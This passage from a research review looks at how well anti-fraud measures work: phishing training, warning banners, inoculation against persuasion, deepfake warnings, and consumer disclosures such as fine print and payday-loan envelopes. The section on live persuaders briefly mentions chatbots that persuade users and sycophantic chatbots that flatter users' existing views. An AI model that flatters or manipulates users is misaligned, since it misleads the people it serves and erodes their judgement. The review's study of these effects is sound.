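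The training page had little chance to work. In a typical month only about one employee in ten clicked, so the rest of the trained groups saw no training that month. The 1.7 points is an average over everyone in those groups, so the effect may have been larger for people who did see a page. But more than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. They were no less likely to finish a repeat session than a first one, which suggests that they lacked interest from the start rather than growing tired of the training.

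Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who saw one and did not finish it. Completing a static page brought no such benefit, and employees who completed several static sessions did worse. Ho and colleagues take this contrast as some evidence that the interactive exercises taught people something. If the only difference were that conscientious people finish their training, they reason, finishing either kind should predict better results. But answering questions takes more effort than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so finishing an interactive exercise may be a stronger sign of conscientiousness. The organisation's compulsory annual course made no detectable difference. Staff who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as staff overdue to repeat it.

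An earlier experiment suggests that training can do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which each received eight simulated phishing emails. Employees assigned to see a training page after a mistake clicked on about 6.1% of the emails, compared with 5.2% for those who saw no page. They also did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often. The page may have falsely reassured them. Among survey respondents who remembered it, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

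If employees barely read the training, something other than its content must explain its benefits in other trials. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested 4,554 employees over six weeks, comparing training with a message that warned of the consequences of failing again but taught nothing about phishing. The message worked at least as well as the training. In interviews, even the employees most susceptible to phishing felt that the training contained nothing new or useful. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly by reminding people of the threat, and that people fall for phishing because they are not paying attention, not because they lack knowledge. Consistent with this, making the training compulsory for the most susceptible employees did not significantly improve their results.

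Employers could send a reminder to all their staff, including the 90% or so who pass any given test, without waiting for them to make a mistake. However, a six-week study cannot show how long the extra vigilance lasts.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) used records from 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large university to study what people do after they click. Of the employees who clicked in one campaign, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase was about 4 points when the next email shared none of the first one's persuasive cues, and 11 points when it used exactly the same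 ones.

That is the opposite of what should happen if people learn to recognise the cues that fooled them. The training may not have caused this, since someone with a particular weakness for, say, emails about money might keep clicking on them whatever the page contains. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the data cannot separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of the training. The design of the page did seem to matter, though, because the increase almost disappeared when the page discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious emails.

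The most favourable recent result comes from a programme of compulsory training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) spent a year studying more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to finish a short course before going back to work. The share of simulated emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

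But the study had no untrained group, so it is hard to tell whether training caused the fall. An employer who tested staff with the holiday-policy email from San Diego in January and the Outlook email in December would see failures drop from 31% to 2% without training anybody. Among the 31 emails in Tóth and colleagues' study, success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. They also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, which they credit to immediate feedback. But the average email succeeded only 5.1% of the time. At that rate, if training did nothing and everyone were equally susceptible, a person with five emails still to come would have about a 77% chance of avoiding them all.

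Overall, the trials with control groups suggest that phishing training helps only slightly, if at all. Compulsory training may work better, but showing that would require comparing employees who had to do it with employees who did not have to.

### Warnings on the suspicious email itself

The 15-month experiment that found harm from training also found a large benefit from a much simpler measure, putting warning banners on suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned employees to see simulated emails with no warning, a short banner saying the email looked suspicious, or a longer banner that also gave reasons, such as a link that did not lead where it appeared to. Employees clicked on about 10.1% of the emails without a banner, 3.6% of those with the short one and 3.3% of those with the long one. The difference between the two banners could be due to chance.

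With a banner, employees don't have to remember a lesson or decide whether it applies to the email in front of them. They also learn that this particular message looks suspicious, whereas a person who has taken a course knows only that some messages are fraudulent. That may be why the reasons in the longer banner added so little, since an employee who has already decided not to click doesn't need them.

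However, the company put banners only on the simulated emails, not on genuine ones that its filter found suspicious, so employees could have learned that the banners were always right. In ordinary use, a filter also flags harmless messages. If 95 of every 100 flagged emails were harmless, staff would have good reason to ignore the banner. The experiment shows that people act on an accurate warning, but not how well they would respond to one that is often wrong.

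Specific warnings seem to help with payments too. Hanoch and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues (2022), who interviewed fraud victims and then tested different messages. Warnings worked best when they appeared on screen just before a person authorised a suspicious payment and stated that this transaction was probably deceptive, instead of giving general advice to beware of fraud.

### Why people ignore a warning in front of them

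Even a well-timed warning can fail. The people who received Bullée and colleagues' leaflet about technical-support scams also got an identity-card holder with a second warning inside. The staged scam required them to enter a number from the back of the card. More than half complied, although many of them must have had the warning in their hands.

A reassuring signal can cancel out a warning. Junger and colleagues' shoppers also had a warning in view, but it was on a form from a friendly researcher. In an experiment by LaRose and Rifon (2007), cited by the Scam Prevention Research Committee, privacy warnings made people see more risk and disclose less, except when a privacy seal was also present. A scammer can easily provide similar reassurance with a logo, a badge number or a polite manner.

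Optimism also makes people discount warnings, even people who don't believe that scams happen only to others. In experiments with fake sweepstakes letters, reviewed by Hanoch and colleagues, nearly half of the participants were at least somewhat willing to get in touch for more information. Some reasoned that this was safe because the sender could learn only what they chose to reveal. They recognised that the letter might be a fraud, but overestimated their ability to stop once they were talking to someone who persuades people for a living.

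People also picture victims as unlike themselves. Survey respondents described the typical victim as elderly, uneducated or gullible, and few readers of a warning would recognise themselves in that description. According to the Committee, personal experience of a bad event sometimes reduces this optimism, and vivid stories about other people may do the same. This could be one reason warnings worked on past victims in the call-centre and mail-fraud trials. Failing a simulated phishing test is also a personal experience, but the employee loses nothing, and some employees felt safer afterwards.

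Strong emotion can stop people from using what they know. Scammers create fear with a call about a grandchild in trouble, or excitement with news of a windfall. The Committee cites one experiment in which people in a heightened emotional state were more inclined to buy falsely advertised products. It also cites research suggesting that people in such a state are less likely to recall and consider earlier warnings. Someone who calmly passes a fraud quiz may therefore do much worse during a frightening phone call. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* quotes a commentary in which Stanley and Smith (2026) argue that researchers should study how people, surroundings and technology combine to create moments of weakness, instead of looking for a fixed type of person who is at risk.

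Finally, people get used to warnings. The Committee considers the evidence for this strong, and adds that people also comply less when they are stressed or have too much to do. But a warning can look familiar and still work. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, banners that looked just like the standard Outlook warnings employees already knew cut clicks by about two-thirds. Those employees received eight test emails in 15 months, whereas a shop assistant or a regular customer may pass the same sign by the till every day.

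People forget a lesson if nobody repeats it, but they also stop noticing reminders they see constantly. One reminder in six months was enough to preserve the benefit in Burke and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has established how frequent reminders can be before people start to ignore them.

### Scammers who prepare for the warning

All of this would be true even if scammers ignored warnings, but they adapt to them, as when they coached gift-card victims to disregard the signs in shops. Such coaching can even make a sign help the scammer, because a caller who predicts the warning and gives an innocent explanation for it looks well informed when the victim sees the sign.

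Scammers can also drop the tactics that people have learned to spot. Training often teaches staff to look for urgency and appeals to authority, but Tóth and colleagues found that neither made an email more likely to succeed. Emails that asked for help or seemed to come from inside the company did slightly better than others. The three most successful emails in San Diego concerned the holiday policy, the dress code and a traffic ticket. An employee watching for alarming messages would have little reason to suspect an email about the dress code. Hanoch and colleagues point out that some clues are disappearing because scammers who write with AI make fewer spelling mistakes.

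Scammers can even use a fraud warning as bait. Charlotte Cowles, a journalist who sometimes covers financial matters, received a call about suspicious activity on her Amazon account. As Hanoch and colleagues recount, people posing as government officials then convinced her she was implicated in serious crimes, told her to speak to no one, and had her hand over $50,000 in cash for safekeeping. She thought she was protecting her savings, so general advice to guard against criminals might only have made the callers' offer more attractive. A specific rule, such as that no government agency collects cash for safekeeping, would have contradicted their story.

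The order to speak to no one matters because a second opinion can help the victim recognise the scam. The Committee cites research suggesting that having another person to talk to helps, perhaps because it interrupts the emotional state the scammer has created. But the second opinion has to come early. Hanoch and colleagues describe Mr Lee, an 82-year-old retired engineer who sent more than $900,000 in ten weeks to a woman he had met online. She had told him they would receive a $15 million inheritance if they married. His children took him to see the president of his bank and an FBI agent, who both tried to explain that it was a scam. Mr Lee, who was depressed and showed signs of early cognitive decline, believed neither of them and set off by car for the city where she claimed to live, 1,000 miles away.

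## How much resistance does inoculation against persuasion give, and how long does it last?

In experiments, inoculation gives moderate protection against persuasion, which usually fades within weeks or months unless something refreshes it. Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of a persuasive attack, together with its refutation, before they make up their minds. The bank president and the FBI agent tried to reason with Mr Lee after he had made up his. Researchers still disagree about whether the most popular modern forms of inoculation improve discernment or only make people more suspicious.

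### Threat, weakened attack and refutation

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. He studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Someone who has never heard a case against brushing has never had to defend the belief, so the first competent argument against it can weaken it a lot.

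An inoculating message first creates a sense of threat by pointing out that a belief is open to attack. It then presents and refutes a weak attack, such as the claim that brushing teeth wears away enamel. People who have seen one attack fail should start preparing their own counterarguments, including some against attacks the message never mentioned.

A bare warning contains only the threat, such as "Car dealers may pressure you." An inoculation would add that a dealer may say another buyer is coming at noon, that dealers can say this whether or not the buyer exists, and that a customer can reply by asking for a call if the other sale falls through.

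In experiments by McGuire and Papageorgis (1961), refuting arguments against a belief protected it from a later attack much more than reading arguments in favour of it, which did little.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled 54 tests. It reported effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than untreated people (d = 0.43), so the average inoculated person resisted better than about 67% of the untreated group. They also resisted better than people given only supportive arguments (d = 0.22). Refuting the same arguments the attack later used was not more effective, to a statistically significant degree, than refuting different ones. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) calls this "umbrella protection".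 People who felt more threatened did not resist significantly more, which fits poorly with the theory's claim that threat is the first step toward resistance.

### What a warning does without a refutation

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reviewed experiments on warnings alone and excluded inoculation studies. Experimenters told participants that they were about to receive a message against their own view. Some measured attitudes after the message, and others measured them between the warning and the message. Separate meta-analyses of these two groups of experiments gave opposite results.

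| When and for whom | Studies | Effect of the warning (d) |
|---|---|---|
| After the message, overall | 17 | 0.38 away from the message |
| After, topic soon affects the person | 6 | 0.92 away |
| After, topic matters little to the person | 6 | None (0.01 away) |
| After, with a distracting task following the warning | 3 | None detectable (0.20 towards) |
| Before the message, overall | 20 | 0.37 towards the message |
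| Before, expert persuader | 12 | 0.71 towards |
| Before, persuader is a peer | 3 | None (0.04 away) |

Warnings reduced the message's effect but did not eliminate it. In seven studies with a control group that got neither a warning nor a message, warned people ended up 0.21 closer to the message's position than the control group did. If these studies are comparable to those behind the 0.38 figure, the message alone would have moved people by about 0.59 (0.38 plus 0.21), and the warning removed roughly two-thirds of that.

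People warned that someone intended to persuade them were about as resistant as people told what that person would argue. Similarly, Orchinik and Rand found that revealing the AI's side had no detectable effect beyond that of a general warning.

Resistance depended heavily on whether people thought about the topic. In several experiments, students heard about an unwelcome university policy, such as a new final exam, that would start either soon or years later. Warnings produced strong resistance when the policy would start soon enough to affect the students, and none when it would not. A distracting task straight after the warning eliminated its effect.

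This also explains why time to prepare helps only some people. Petty and Cacioppo (1977) asked warned participants to write down their thoughts before the message. In both experiments, according to Wood and Quinn, these participants finished about 0.75 further from the message's position than people who received neither the warning nor the message. But an earlier meta-analysis by Benoit (1998) found that the length of time between warning and message made no difference. Extra time helps people who spend it thinking of objections, so a cooling-off period may do little for a customer who doesn't think about the purchase again until it ends.

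Before the message arrived, people moved towards its position even though nobody had yet argued for it. This shift was largest when they expected an expert or a highly persuasive message, and it disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn conclude that people were protecting their self-image. Someone who expects to be persuaded can avoid looking gullible by agreeing in advance.

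A warning that stresses how capable the other side is could therefore backfire. A buyer who hears that the seller's negotiator is brilliant might lower his goals before the first offer. The risk is probably smaller when the stakes are high, since on topics that affected people directly, the early shift was in the opposite direction, by 0.31. The early agreement also disappeared once people had heard the message, so it would do most harm to someone who commits to a price or signs something before then.

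All of these warnings came within 15 minutes of the message, so the two meta-analyses cannot show how long a warning lasts.

### Showing people that they can be fooled

People do not prepare for an attack they expect to work only on others. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tried to overcome this with lessons on deceptive advertising (*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, 2002). The lessons taught students to ask whether an authority in an advertisement was a real expert on the product or, for example, a model dressed as one. In the first two experiments, the lessons made advertisements with false authorities less persuasive. In the first, they also made advertisements with genuine experts more persuasive, so students became more discerning.

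The third experiment compared two ways of telling students that they were vulnerable. One version of the lesson simply stated it. In the other, students first looked at an advertisement with a fake stockbroker and wrote down how convincing they found it. They then reread their answers and learned that if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. Only the students who had this evidence of their own mistake became significantly more resistant to deceptive advertisements. This fits Weinstein and Klein's finding that listing risk factors did not reduce people's optimism about health risks.

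Simulated phishing tests also show people that they have been fooled, but they have helped much less. The students had the lesson in front of them during the experiment, whereas the hospital employees often closed the training page within seconds. Proof of a mistake probably helps only people who stay long enough to learn from it. It may also matter that the students had just recorded their own judgement, so they could not easily blame the mistake on a careless click.

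Komissarov argues that people who use AI need the same kind of experience. He thinks a student who has believed a chatbot's invented citation will be harder to mislead than one who has only heard that chatbots invent things. He reports that students on his courses became more selective in their trust after such failures, but these are his own informal observations.

### Games, videos and how quickly they wear off

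McGuire's messages protected one belief at a time. Newer versions of inoculation teach people to recognise techniques that could appear in a message on any subject. *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) describes one of these, a browser game called Bad News. The player runs a fake-news operation and practises six techniques: polarising people, stirring up emotion, spreading conspiracy theories, trolling, deflecting blame and impersonating others online.

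In the first study, which had no control group, people who had chosen to play the game rated false items as less reliable afterwards, with an effect size of 0.52. A randomised trial, *Good News about Bad News*, found a similar effect of 0.60, using headlines that players had not seen in the game.

Videos can reach more people than a game. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language, false choices and scapegoating, and ran some as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, a random sample of viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used, and they were right about five percentage points more often than a control group. Komissarov puts the cost at about $0.05 a view, so each extra correct answer cost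 roughly $1. That is cheap, but naming a technique in a quiz is much easier than rejecting a false claim one wants to believe.

*Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) compared people who played the inoculation game Bad News with people who played Tetris. When the researchers tested players at regular intervals, the inoculation effect lasted at least three months. Without those tests, it had faded after two months and was no longer statistically significant. The repeated tests seem to have worked as boosters.

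*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on 11,759 people. Written and video inoculations could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened their resistance as it faded. In older studies, Banas and Rains found that resistance tended to decline after two weeks, although that decline could be due to chance.

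So inoculation has the same problem as the lesson on investment fraud, which still worked after six months only for people who had received a reminder. A single session could help someone who expects a difficult negotiation next week, but it is a poor defence against a scam call that may come at any time in the next five years.

### Discernment or suspicion?

Many trials of the games judged success mainly by ratings of false headlines, the practice that Guay and colleagues object to. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) therefore reanalysed earlier experiments using receiver operating characteristic analysis. Like d-prime, this method separates discernment from a general readiness to say "false", but it uses the full range of a person's ratings. Its usual score is the chance that a person rates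 a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If a player rates every headline one point lower after the game, the false ones are rated less reliable but the score does not change.

The games did not raise this score, but players became more likely to call any news false. One of the five reanalysed experiments was the randomised trial of Bad News. Its participants also rated three true tweets, which the published report left out.

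*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) reports four new replications with more true tweets. In all four, the game reduced belief in false tweets, but it reduced belief in true ones as much, or nearly as much. The researchers add that players may have changed how they used the rating scale rather than what they believed. A later test in India, *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no significant overall change in discernment or suspicion.

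The main reply, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), came from a team that included van der Linden. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment. Stafford's blog post on the exchange, *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes the team's conclusion that the improvement came without a general bias towards answering "false".

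The reply uses far more data than the critique, so its result should carry more weight for inoculation as a whole. It is less decisive for the Bad News game, because pooling the game's results with those of successful video trials could hide a weak effect, and because the four replications and the Indian test found little or no gain from playing it.

The choice of test items may explain some of the disagreement. The video trials compared manipulative posts with neutral posts on the same subjects, so a viewer who had learned to spot emotional language could tell them apart. Emotional language is a less reliable sign in real news, since a true report of a massacre is emotional and a false statistic can be dry. Training people to spot manipulation techniques improves their discernment only to the extent that liars use those techniques more than honest people do. This is a serious limit in commerce,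 where honest sellers also mention deadlines, quote experts and appeal to emotion.

Even successful inoculations can have narrow effects. In exploratory analyses, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that one inoculation made people slightly better (0.11) at judging false statements that favoured delaying climate action. It did not help them judge true statements that favoured delay, or true or false statements that favoured action.

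Practice on both true and false items looks more promising. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that discernment improved when players also did exercises that told them whether their answers were right. A player who sees only fakes never learns which honest messages she would have rejected. DeLiema and colleagues' trainees got the same kind of feedback as they learned to sort real emails and websites from fraudulent ones.

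### Warned viewers of deepfakes

A warning should work best when it identifies a specific item as fake, since the viewer no longer has to detect anything. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated videos of people doing or saying things they never did or said. In two of the paper's three experiments, the video showed a fictional local official appearing to admit, in a secretly filmed conversation in a bar, to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others received no warning.

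Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. The second experiment also used a real recording of an actor giving the same confession. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words, and gave an average rating of −0.29.

| Average rating of guilt | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
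|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect relative to the control group, close to the roughly two-thirds found in older studies of forewarning. People who did not believe the warning accounted for only some of the remaining influence. Of the 47 people who had read either warning before the deepfake and agreed that it was fake, 45% still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the control group, 10% gave a comparable reason.

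The warnings also made people doubt the real confession. This effect was smaller than for the deepfake, but the difference could be due to chance. The general warning lowered ratings of guilt but didn't make people more likely to say the video was a deepfake, which looks like general suspicion. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings at all.

Participants were judging a fictional man in a story, so some may have treated the video as part of the plot despite the label. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used a different fictional story in a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, a deepfake witness named a local politician as the driver in a hit-and-run crash. Warned viewers again thought the politician less guilty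 than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who had not seen the video.

In the second experiment, a voiceover also introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation only halved the video's effect, compared with its effect on an unwarned audience that thought she was a doctor.

Some of the remaining influence may have been reasonable, because the label said that the content was "likely to be false", which left some chance it was true, and nothing else in the story identified the driver. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their understanding of an event and will fill them with discredited information if they have nothing better. A warning removes an explanation without supplying another. Naming a different driver, or giving proof that the politician was elsewhere,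 might work better, but these experiments tested neither.

### An attacker who can answer back

In all of these experiments the attack was fixed, whereas a salesperson or a chatbot can respond to objections. The customer who has learned to ask for a call if the other buyer drops out may hear that the manager won't hold the price until then, and the lesson did not provide an answer to that. The umbrella protection that Banas and Rains found suggests that some resistance carries over to unfamiliar arguments, but it does not show that resistance survives a series of replies aimed at each objection in turn.

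A live conversation also leaves less time to think. Warnings lost their effect when people had to do a simple task right after reading them, and following a fast talker could have the same effect. A short notice still halved the persuasive effect of Orchinik and Rand's chatbots, so some protection survives. But that notice only warned people and did not inoculate them, and Komissarov describes the use of inoculation against distortion by AI as empirically untested. A good trial would expose inoculated, warned and untreated people to the same live persuader, and include some honest advisers.

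Sycophancy is a further difficulty, because McGuire designed inoculation to protect beliefs from attack. A flattering chatbot supports what the user already thinks, so she has no attack to recognise or refute. Komissarov accepts that users would have to learn when to trust an answer, instead of how to defend an opinion.

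## Do disclosures protect customers and clients?

Disclosures protect customers and clients less than lawmakers hope, and some mainly help the side that makes them. A disclosure is information that one side must give the other about terms, risks, motives or identity. It usually comes from the more capable counterparty, which writes it, chooses where to put it and can change its own behaviour afterwards, whereas warnings about fraud or misinformation usually come from someone on the listener's side, such as a bank or a researcher. Short, concrete statements of cost have helped some borrowers, but almost nobody reads long contract terms, and an adviser who admits to a conflict of interest may go on to give worse advice.

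### Terms that almost nobody opens

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read at most a small part of it. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that making the agreement more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were.

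Some customers may not understand the disclosures they read. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) cites a study by Sovern and colleagues (2015) in which most people did not know whether a contract they had just read contained an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, and 74% skipped it by choosing a "quick join" button. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Another required users to give up their first-born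 child as payment. Of the students, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

Older people were not much more careful. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, and 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ". The participants thought they were reviewing a new site, so they had less reason to be careful than someone signing a mortgage. Acceptance is also weaker evidence of not reading than a missed clause, because someone who noticed the demand could have agreed to it as a joke, knowing no court would enforce it. But the students also missed the clause about sharing data, which was plausible.

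### Why not reading can be reasonable

A shopper who reads the terms usually cannot change them, so reading helps only if the shopper can find another seller with better terms. If a contract takes 45 minutes to read and has a 1% chance of containing a clause that will cost the shopper $100, reading it saves at most $1 on average. McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that Americans would each need an average of 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read every privacy policy they encountered, and that is for privacy policies alone.

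The few shoppers who read licences seem to choose sensibly which ones to read. In an earlier version of their study, with a smaller sample, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) found that shoppers were more likely to open the licence when the company was small or the product was freeware, both of which people have more reason to suspect. With larger companies, shoppers may have relied on reputation.

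Some economists have argued that the minority of buyers who read the terms can protect everyone else. If enough buyers compare terms, and sellers cannot tell which buyers do, sellers have to offer everyone decent terms to keep those buyers. In a numerical example by Schwartz and Wilde (1979), who developed the argument, the market works well when a third of buyers are informed. The share of software shoppers who open the licence is less than a hundredth of that. Bakos and colleagues estimated that adding one term buyers would like, a promise of maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every customer who had opened the licence. Sellers may still treat customers well to protect their reputations, but so few customers read the licence that sellers have little reason to worry about losing them.

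It makes sense for each shopper to skip reading the contract, but this leaves all of them exposed to unfavorable terms. More disclosure doesn't solve this, since a longer contract takes more time to read and is just as hard to change.

### Feeling bound by unread terms

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that contract terms nobody reads before signing can still do harm, because people read them after something has gone wrong. Their participants considered William, who buys a car on a payment plan called "Frank's No Fee Financing". The salesperson tells him there are no fees. He signs without reading the contract, finds that he is paying $2.99 with every instalment, and then discovers that the contract mentions the charge.

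| Agreed with the statement | Laypeople | Law students and graduates |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make him pay | 32% | 21% |

Most laypeople thought that William had been treated unfairly and would have to put up with it. In a second experiment, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked people what they would do in a similar position. When the contract disclosed the fee, 73% said they would simply pay. When the seller told the same lie but the contract did not mention a fee, only 15% said they would pay, and 57% said they would take legal action. Few people in the first group planned to complain or leave a bad review, though neither requires a legal case.

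A third experiment removed the lie instead. People felt about as bound by a fee in the fine print when the seller had lied about it as when the seller had said nothing. In a scenario about an "unlimited" phone plan, though, 52% would have done something about the charge when the seller had lied, compared with 25% when nobody had. The lie made almost no difference to whether people would act in scenarios about a car loan and a mortgage.

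People who feel bound in this way are often, but not always, mistaken about the law. In 2005, a US federal appeals court ruled against borrowers whose loan officer had misdescribed a penalty in their mortgage, because they could have read the contract. Even the legally trained participants were split equally on William's chances. But regulators have recovered money in similar cases. Vertrue, a marketing company, sold "risk-free" club memberships and buried the charges in the fine print for more than two decades before a court ordered it to repay nearly $30 million to over 500,000 customers. That is less than $60 each, too little for most people to sue over, so catching such a company depends on customers complaining.

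These disputes were imagined, and people who say they would sue often don't, which suggests that real customers complain even less. Telling people about laws against deceptive selling made them less inclined to treat the contract as final, but did not remove the effect of the fine print. So even when fine print doesn't inform customers before a sale, it can protect the seller afterward, because customers blame themselves for not reading it.

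### Fee limits and a notice in the same law

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 restricted certain fees and required a new notice on monthly statements, which makes it possible to compare disclosure with a more direct remedy. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) studied both measures using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which banks run in much the same way, so the researchers compared how costs changed on the two kinds of card after the law took effect.

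The CARD Act's limits on credit card fees saved borrowers an estimated $11.9 billion a year. People with low credit scores saved about $58 per account per year, compared with about $8 for everyone else. The largest part of the saving for low-score borrowers came from charges for going over the credit limit. The Act allowed these charges only if the customer had explicitly agreed to them.

The notice showed how long minimum payments would take to clear the balance, what that would cost, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. The share of accounts paying at the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this saved at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved. The saving could be lower, because they could not tell whether people who switched to the suggested payment would otherwise have paid less or more.

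Banks had warned that they would raise interest rates to recover the lost fees. The researchers found no sign of this, although they could not rule out an increase that offset up to 61% of the savings. Even an increase that large would leave borrowers $4.6 billion a year better off, roughly 80 times the most the notice could have saved them.

The comparison is imperfect because the two measures dealt with different costs. Cardholders need spare cash to repay faster, but not to benefit from a lower late fee. Many online customers would also have seen the notice only if they opened a PDF of their statement. But these differences are part of the explanation, since the notice helped only people who read it and acted, while borrowers who ignored the subject still paid lower fees.

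Fee limits also work best where disclosure has failed. Agarwal and colleagues explain that limiting one fee lowers the total price only if competition is imperfect and customers overlook some of what they pay. If customers noticed every fee and compared total prices, competition would already have pushed the total down to the lender's costs, and the lender would respond to a limit on one fee by raising another.

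### An envelope that reduced payday borrowing

A disclosure can change what people do if it tells them something they can use. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2009) reports a test of several disclosures at 77 branches of a large American payday lender. A payday loan is a small advance that the borrower repays from the next pay cheque, for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed. Borrowers who cannot repay often renew the loan and pay the fee again.

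American law already required the lender to state the annual percentage rate, which is typically over 400%. Many borrowers said it was 15%, apparently confusing it with the fee per $100. The lender's staff normally hand over the cash in an envelope. For two weeks, they used envelopes printed with a message that varied at random by branch and day. One message compared the annual rate with the rates on other kinds of loan. Another showed how many times people typically renew a loan before paying it off. The third added up the fees on a $300 loan.

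| Time the $300 remains unpaid | Payday loan fees | Credit card interest |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $45 | $2.50 |
| Three months | $270 | $15 |

Over the next four months, people who received the third envelope were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow in a given pay cycle, an 11% fall. The dollar figures reduced the amount borrowed per pay cycle by $55, the annual rates by $38 and the renewals by $28. At $15 per $100, borrowing $55 less saves about $8 in fees per pay cycle, for the price of printing an envelope. Some envelopes also contained a savings planner, which had no effect.

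The envelope arrived too late to affect the loan inside it. But the borrower still had it when deciding whether to repay or renew, and it gave the cost of renewing in dollars. A $45 fee may seem tolerable for getting through a fortnight, and a borrower who thinks about only one fortnight at a time never adds the repeated fees up to $270. The comparison with a credit card seems to have helped even though most payday borrowers had little chance of using one instead. It showed them how expensive the loan was, and they could respond by borrowing less.

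The records behind this result came from one lender, so they would not show whether someone had borrowed from a competitor. They also do not show whether people who borrowed less were better off, or whether some missed a rent payment. According to Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), the effect was confined to people whose loans were small relative to their income, perhaps because those with larger loans were trapped in a cycle of debt. Bertrand and Morse (2017), in their entry in the American Economic Association's registry of trials, take no position on whether better disclosure is enough to fix payday lending, but note that it is cheap.

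### Advisers who admit to a conflict of interest

Advice, unlike a loan fee printed on an envelope, can change in response to a disclosure. A professional has a conflict of interest when her duty to a client is at odds with her own interests, as when a doctor prescribes a drug whose maker funds her research. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure. The hope is that clients who know about the conflict will discount the advice by the right amount.

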